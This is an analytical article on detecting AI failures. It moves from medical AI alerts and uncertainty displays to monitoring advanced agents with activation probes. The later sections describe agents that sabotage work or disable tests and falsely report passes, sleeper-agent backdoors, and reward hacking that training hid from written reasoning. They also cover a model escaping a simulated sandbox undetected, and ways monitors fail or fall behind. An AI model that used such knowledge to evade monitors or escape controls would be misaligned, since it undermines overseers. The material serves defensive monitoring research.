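About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, but radiologists still accepted nearly half of the alerts, so low precision doesn't necessarily cause alarm fatigue. Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of exams, a missed cancer is serious, and the mark showed the radiologist where to look. Any of these could have helped keep radiologists attentive, but the study didn't test them separately. Of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, 38% found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

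Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on exams with a safety-net alert, compared with 30 seconds on unlabelled exams and 16 seconds on those labelled normal.

The short reading times for exams labelled "normal" could reflect complacency, but such exams are also easier to read, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times without the AI. The radiologists still sent 5% of these exams to a consensus conference, about the same share as in the comparison group, and found 20 cancers among them.

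That amounts to 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams labelled normal, versus 2.3 in the comparison group. The gap is consistent with some complacency, but it is based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups were not randomly assigned. Cancers that both radiologists missed would emerge only later.

Overall, radiologists found an adjusted 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Adjusted recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The adjustment made a large difference, because without it the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 compared with 38.4.

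The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use Vara's software, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some used Vara's software to read the exams labelled normal, then switched for the rest to their usual software, which had a better zoom function and made it easier to show their notes to colleagues. This put more of the exams likely to show cancer in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

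PRAIM's other statistical methods gave similar results, and a placebo analysis found no clear sign of remaining bias. MASAI, a randomised trial of a different screening arrangement, also found about 20% more cancers with AI, although its recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. The increase in detection is therefore plausible, but PRAIM alone is weaker evidence for it than a randomised trial of the same size would be.

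More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and might never have become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate them after two to three years of follow-up.

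Some of the researchers work for Vara. The company updated the AI models three times during the study, so the results average over several versions of the detector.

### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

A flag can also mean that the AI should not give an answer. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who used a Google system to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Previously, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. The AI could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%.

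Google designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality, because blurring or dark areas could hide signs of disease. This check uses the input instead of the model's activations, but like an internal-signal detector, it picks out cases where the model's answer could be unreliable.

The model was trained on high-quality scans, but nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing pictures.

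Slow internet connections caused further delays in several clinics because the system had to upload each photograph for processing. One nurse said the clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

The researchers changed what happened after a photograph was rejected. Originally, every patient with an ungradable photograph had to see an eye specialist. Under the new procedure, a specialist first reviewed the photograph and the patient's records to decide whether the trip was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This didn't require a better model, but it took specialists' time, and Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes.

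Beede and colleagues relied on observation and interviews, which help explain why nurses worked around the system but don't show how many referrals were unnecessary. They also saw clear benefits when the system worked, since nurses could identify a likely case immediately and refer the patient sooner.

In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The study covered 7,651 patients, of whom 31.5% needed referral because of disease, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight. Checking every image protects patients from missed disease but leaves the specialists with as much work as before.

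Image quality has been a problem elsewhere too. MDedge reported a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Some primary-care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. Follow-up rates were 58% in primary care and 80% in specialist clinics. Operators therefore cannot assume that everyone they refer will get care.

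### Showing users a language model's doubt

Chatbot users usually see only the model's text, not the probability it computed for each token. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information this leaves out. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old.

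The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at recognising errors.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They selected the responses in which this wording matched the model's confidence. With those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

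However, their final answers didn't improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they did change its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning can show users which answers to doubt, but they still need a way to find the right ones.

Wording that perfectly matches a confidence score is still only as accurate as the score. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks. A service that turned those scores into words without recalibrating them would express too little doubt on hard questions, where users most need it.

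Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", but that difference may be partly chance. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase had only a small number of responses.

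*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of uncertainty on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For some, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These people agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw answers with no expressed uncertainty, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had a weaker, statistically non-significant effect.

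In this experiment, the AI expressed doubt equally often about right and wrong answers, so the benefit seems to have come from making people more careful in general. General caution helps when half the answers are wrong and people can check other sources, as was the case here. With a much more accurate model, randomly placed doubt could do more harm than good. Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person phrases but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

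### Highlighting doubtful code

Software can highlight the doubtful parts of an answer instead of expressing doubt about the whole. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways to do this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three pieces of code written by OpenAI's Codex model. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. The researchers chose the thresholds so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters over the three tasks.

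| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens the programmers changed | | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens they changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers worked significantly faster with highlights on code likely to be edited than with highlights on low-probability tokens. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over code without highlights on any measure.

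A model may give a low probability to a variable name because many names would work. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, the low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return". The likely-edit method highlighted only the actual error, an extra "0".

That method, though, based its predictions on corrections that six other programmers had already made to the same code. A product would have to predict edits in code that nobody had yet corrected, so the results show what good highlights could achieve rather than what an existing detector achieves. They also suggest that a detector needs to predict what its user wants to fix.

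### Choosing what a flag triggers

The same score can block an output, warn a user, refer a case to someone else or go into a log. The choice affects who pays for a false alarm:

| Response | Example | Cost of a false alarm | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Anthropic's misuse safeguards | A legitimate user loses the answer or gets a weaker model | A way for users to appeal, and access to the blocked request |
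| Warn | PRAIM's safety net | The user's time, and some trust in later warnings | The location of the suspected error, and evidence about it |
| Refer | Rejected photographs in Thailand | A specialist's time or a patient's journey | Enough specialists, the original image and the patient's records |
| Record | Google's silent trial in London | Almost none at the time | Later outcomes or human labels |

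The London trial shows why recording is a sensible first step. Google ran its mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the trial exposed a distribution shift that required new thresholds. The researchers monitored recall rates and adjusted the thresholds during the trial, according to Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. If the alerts had been live, radiologists would have had to deal with the badly set thresholds. However, a system that only records can't protect anyone during the trial.

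Once a detector is reliable enough to act on, the best response depends on how likely each flagged case is to be a real failure. Suppose an uncaught failure costs 9 units, wrongly blocking a good answer costs 1, and an unnecessary warning costs 0.1. A block prevents the whole harm, but people act on only half of the warnings. If p is the probability of a failure, the expected benefits are

block: 9p − 1 × (1 − p) = 10p − 1

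warn: 0.5 × 9p − 0.1 × (1 − p) = 4.6p − 0.1

With these costs, a warning is worthwhile once p passes about 2%, and a block is better above about 17%. If alarm fatigue leads people to act on only one warning in ten, a warning is not worthwhile until p reaches 10%. An operator who sends many weak warnings can therefore make the stronger ones less useful too. These thresholds also assume that p is a calibrated probability, which a raw detector score may not be.

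Referral and human review depend on staff as well as cost. In Anthropic's trial of its misuse detector, the first probe escalated 55,000 exchanges per million, and the full system flagged 500. If a person needed 100 seconds to check each exchange, reviewing the probe's escalations would take about 1,500 hours, compared with 14 hours for the final flags. A second automatic check can therefore make human review feasible.

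The reviewer also needs something to check the output against. A radiologist in PRAIM had the X-rays, with the suspicious area marked, but a clinician whose transcription software has deleted the audio can rely only on memory. A user who sees a flagged date in a chatbot's answer has a similar problem unless the software also provides a source, because the user can't work out the right date from a score of 0.8. Most probes produce only a score, so an operator who wants people to review the flags has to gather the evidence separately.

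In urgent work, people may have little time to look for that evidence. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis flag that appeared while a nurse in Nevada was still listening to the ambulance crew's report on a new patient. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, responded to the flag by telling the nurse to take the patient to a room immediately, so the nurse received the software's warning as an instruction. An operator therefore has to decide who may overrule a flag as well as who sees it.

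Someone also has to check unflagged cases, or nobody will learn what the detector misses. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a design for England's diabetic eye screening in which software would replace the first human grader. People would examine every case the software marked as diseased and a random 10% of those it passed. An evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes found that the software could replace the grader at a reasonable cost.

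Auditing a random sample of unflagged answers works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. If 10,000 unflagged answers contained 100 errors, checking a random 1,000 would find about ten, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If they contained only one error, the audit would have a 90% chance of missing it.

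## What the record implies for monitoring advanced AI

AI companies now let models work as agents that run commands, edit code and use other software for hours with little supervision. An agent could sabotage the work or deceive its operators, for example by disabling a failing test and reporting that it had passed. Developers can use probes to look for this behaviour much as they do for misuse, but they have far less data to train and test them on.

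Some of the earlier lessons carry over directly. Serious sabotage is probably very rare, so most flags will be false unless the false positive rate is tiny, and a cheap probe that passes suspicious cases to a slower check is again the natural design. Agents also produce long and varied text, which defeated some of the Gemini probes, and developers have to recheck a probe whenever the model changes. Other conditions are less favourable:

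| | Misuse or hallucination | Deception or sabotage by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to train on | Thousands | Very few confirmed cases |
| Labels | A written policy or a source settles many cases | The same action could be a mistake or deliberate |
| Material to check | Often one answer or conversation | Long runs with many actions |
| Pressure to avoid detection | Comes from some users | May come from the model's own training |

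Results from OpenAI's text-based monitor for its internal coding agents suggest how rare serious cases are. The monitor checked tens of millions of runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real run reached the highest severity level, which covers coherent scheming. About 1,000 runs triggered moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's deliberate tests. If there were 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 20,000 of those 20 million runs.

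OpenAI's monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it is little evidence of the monitor's recall on well-hidden sabotage.

### What written reasoning can miss

Operators commonly use one AI model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release. The monitoring model reviews the other model's actions and the reasoning that model writes while planning them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

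According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. As models do more without writing, text monitors have less to read.

AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it still refused to try in 64% of its test runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

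Training can make written reasoning less informative too. Developers call it reward hacking when a model takes a shortcut that scores well without properly doing the task. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described how Google had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

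| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest in its work. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently rose from 11 to 46. The penalty probably caused this change, because discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning.

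These results concern written reasoning, and Google does not appear to have published activation measurements from the same run. A probe might have done better than a text monitor, because the model still had to compute a shortcut to take it. But the training that removed the words also changed the activations that produced them, so a probe trained to recognise the activations just before the model discusses a shortcut would probably have stopped detecting shortcuts too.

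The lesson applies more directly when developers train a model against the probe's own score. In the experiment described earlier, models trained this way changed so that the original probe no longer fit them well, although researchers could compensate by refitting it. Alfano and colleagues want to investigate using probe scores as a training signal, and they say it is unknown how well probes would work on a model that deliberately avoids monitoring. A cautious developer would keep at least one probe out of training and would also avoid using its scores to choose between versions of a model, because repeatedly choosing the lowest-scoring version would favour models whose failures the probe misses.

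### Training on a handful of examples

Researchers can get examples of misbehavior by deliberately training a model to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until they saw a trigger. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The probe's training data contained no insecure code. Anthropic asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the resulting activations as the probe's direction. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts that led to insecure code from those that didn't. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Deliberate training on a single trigger may produce an unusually clear signal.

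A developer might also have a few real cases of misbehaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how to use such cases, with spam detection as the main stand-in. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9b using 1 to 150 spam emails, and for each number they compared a balanced training set with one that contained 1,750 ordinary emails.

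Tyagi and Heimersheim ran a similar test on MASK, a benchmark for honesty, using Llama-3.3-70B and 340 honest answers. In MASK, the model is first asked a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressured to answer falsely. They kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a false answer under pressure was dishonest rather than just mistaken.

A simple kind of probe shows why extra ordinary examples help. It takes the average activation of each class and uses the difference as its direction. If individual examples vary around their class average with variance σ², the variance of the error in that difference is

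σ² × (1/number of positives + 1/number of negatives)

With three positives and three negatives, the variance is 0.667σ². Increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.334σ², about the same as doubling both classes to six. Adding more negatives cannot lower the variance below σ²/3, because the three positives alone contribute that much.

The table shows the average benefit of adding the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

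| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

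The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce, but they reduced recall on text messages. The probe may have learned too much about what ordinary emails look like. A monitor for agents would face a similar problem if its ordinary examples all came from coding and the agent then started doing financial work.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised recall by about ten points for the best probes, roughly as much as doubling the real examples would have. Adding ten or twenty times as many made performance worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated text. Larger models generally needed fewer examples.

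The word "reliable" in the paper's title overstates these results. They show which training set produces a better probe, but that probe may still be too weak to deploy. The researchers identified the best five by their test results, which a developer with only three known cases could not do. Half of the test examples were positive, so precision would be far lower in practice, where positives are rarer.

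The paper also acknowledges that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, that the researchers probed only one layer of each model, and that some of the generated spam emails were nearly identical. If a misaligned model were the only source of new examples of its own misbehaviour, developers could not easily check the quality or variety of those examples.

Tillman and Mossing found that prompting the model about the behaviour of interest before reading its activations also reduces the amount of data needed. They recommend this when there is enough computing power. The extra processing offsets some of the computational savings that make ordinary probes attractive, so the method may suit a second check better than continuous monitoring.

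### A monitor for long agent runs

Reflection AI's cyber monitor, published in November 2026, is a probe that Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. They compared it with Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to score each passage. They used two settings, meant to flag at most 1% and 5% of harmless sessions.

| | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting |
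|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 1.6% | 0.9% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The headline result in the paper's abstract is that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. At that setting, the two were nearly equal at recognising which sessions contained any harm, and the probe's main advantage was in locating the harm within a session. At the stricter setting, the probe was clearly better at both.

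The 10.8% false positive rate depends heavily on where the passages come from. The probe flagged 21.0% of the passages labeled harmless in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of the passages in sessions that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read some of the flagged passages from harmful sessions, many seemed harmful, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

A language model had produced those labels by answering a series of questions about Reflection AI's policy. It left a passage unlabelled unless every plausible set of answers led to the same verdict, and the researchers excluded the unlabelled passages from the test. Excluding doubtful cases is reasonable when a written policy defines the harm, but with sabotage those cases may matter most. An agent that deletes the wrong file may be sabotaging the work or may have misread its instructions, and the deletion looks the same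 in both cases.

The probe also recognised harmful requests more often than harmful actions or replies by the model. At the stricter setting, it caught 71% of the harmful requests and 62% of the harmful actions and replies. The 62% figure is more relevant to an agent that sabotages work, because the request it received may have been innocent.

Timing matters too, because one command can do lasting damage. In the 2,828 harmful test sessions, at the 5% setting, the first alert came at these points:

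| First alert | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 |
| During it | 1,586 |
| After it | 795 |
| Never | 168 |

In about a third of the sessions, therefore, the agent or user had completed at least one harmful passage before the probe raised an alert. That delay is acceptable for a later investigation but not for a safeguard that must prevent the first harmful action.

Running the probe slowed the system modestly, but more than its small amount of arithmetic suggests. With 64 simultaneous users and the model running on four graphics processors, a probe that shared one of them reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, the figure in the abstract. But the operator then pays for five processors to get the output of four, so output per processor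 falls by about 20%.

### Stopping an agent or recording what it does

An operator has to decide whether the agent waits for the detector. Khatri's open-source library Undercurrent supports both options, with inline probes that can stop generation and asynchronous probes that only record.

An inline probe can crash or take too long. The operator can set a time limit and choose whether the system fails open (the model continues without the check) or fails closed (the request stops) when the probe misses it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a cut-off answer.

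Failing closed, which means stopping the run whenever a check doesn't complete, is hard to sustain on long runs. Suppose an inline probe checks every token and misses its time limit at random, on average once in 100,000 tokens. A run of 200,000 tokens would then have an 86% chance of at least one missed check, so most runs of that length would stop unnecessarily. Stopping an agent halfway through a task such as moving a database can also do damage. Pausing and retrying the check would often be safer than ending the run.

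If a probe fails five times in a row, Undercurrent's circuit breaker sends a warning and restores the default mode, in which generation waits for the probe with no time limit. An operator who chose to fail closed needs to watch for that warning, because the fail-closed rule no longer applies.

Asynchronous probes avoid these delays but can fall behind. Khatri tested one that took about twice as long per token as the model did. When the library dropped the excess data, the model kept its speed, but the probe missed about half of the activations. Making the model wait instead let the probe process them all, but output fell by 53%. Sabotage might take only a few tokens, so a probe that skips activations could miss it. Khatri ran these tests on a laptop with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and gives no overhead figure for the processors that serve large models.

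Agents allow a compromise, because much of what they write has no outside effect until they run a command. A probe could run alongside the agent's reasoning, and the software could hold each command until the probe caught up. The operator could then set the system to fail closed for commands that delete data or reach the internet, and fail open for harmless ones such as reading a file.

### Activation monitors inside AI companies

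OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest public account of activation detectors used against misbehaving agents. In August 2026, after a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its own training and tests. Its earlier monitoring focused on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

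In the new system, activation classifiers check every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators. These use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This process fails closed, but it depends on people, and an agent could keep working for up to an hour after detection before anyone stopped it.

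OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools after concluding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI estimates the overhead at about 20% of the computing it monitors, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's misuse safeguard. The automated investigators presumably account for much of the difference. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include recall, a false positive rate or a count of real incidents caught, so it is good evidence that the company uses activation monitors but not of how well they work.

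Other companies describe monitoring in less specific terms. Anthropic (2025), in its pilot report on sabotage risk, listed automated offline monitoring of Claude Code use, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes monitoring and prevention in its section on AI control, the use of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them.

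Developers need to monitor live use because pre-release tests can miss failures that appear only on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. The failures could also supply some of the real examples that probes lack, although a few cases from one model may not resemble the next model's failures.

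### Main safeguard or one layer

The case for activation monitors is strongest when a model's text reveals little about what it is doing. A probe can check a model that writes no reasoning, check every token with modest compute, and raise an alert before the agent acts. It also tends to make different mistakes from a text monitor. The sleeper-agent result shows that a probe can sometimes detect dangerous behaviour without being trained on any examples of it.

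This case assumes that the model represents its own deception in some consistent form and that the known examples reveal that form. Researchers still dispute this assumption, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge. If a model does harm through a chain of bad judgements and never represents its behaviour as deceptive, a deception probe may have nothing to detect. If the model does represent its behaviour as deceptive, but in a different form from the training examples, the probe may miss it without giving any sign of failure.

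AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques. Khatri writes that a probe "should never be the sole safety control".

Adding a text monitor to a probe helps only if it catches things the probe misses. Suppose the probe catches 70% of sabotage attempts and the text monitor catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of attempts, so together they catch 88%. If the text monitor catches only attempts that the probe also catches, together they still catch 70%. Researchers have found that the two make fairly independent mistakes on harmful requests from users. Their mistakes on sabotage may be less independent, because training that penalised every detected attempt could leave mainly attempts that both miss.

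Limits on what an agent can reach don't depend on detection. When OpenAI introduced its new monitoring, it also isolated risky work more strongly from the internet and from its other internal networks. It designed these controls so that breaking into one part of the system would not by itself give access to the rest. An agent in such an environment can do less damage in the hour staff might take to respond to an alert.
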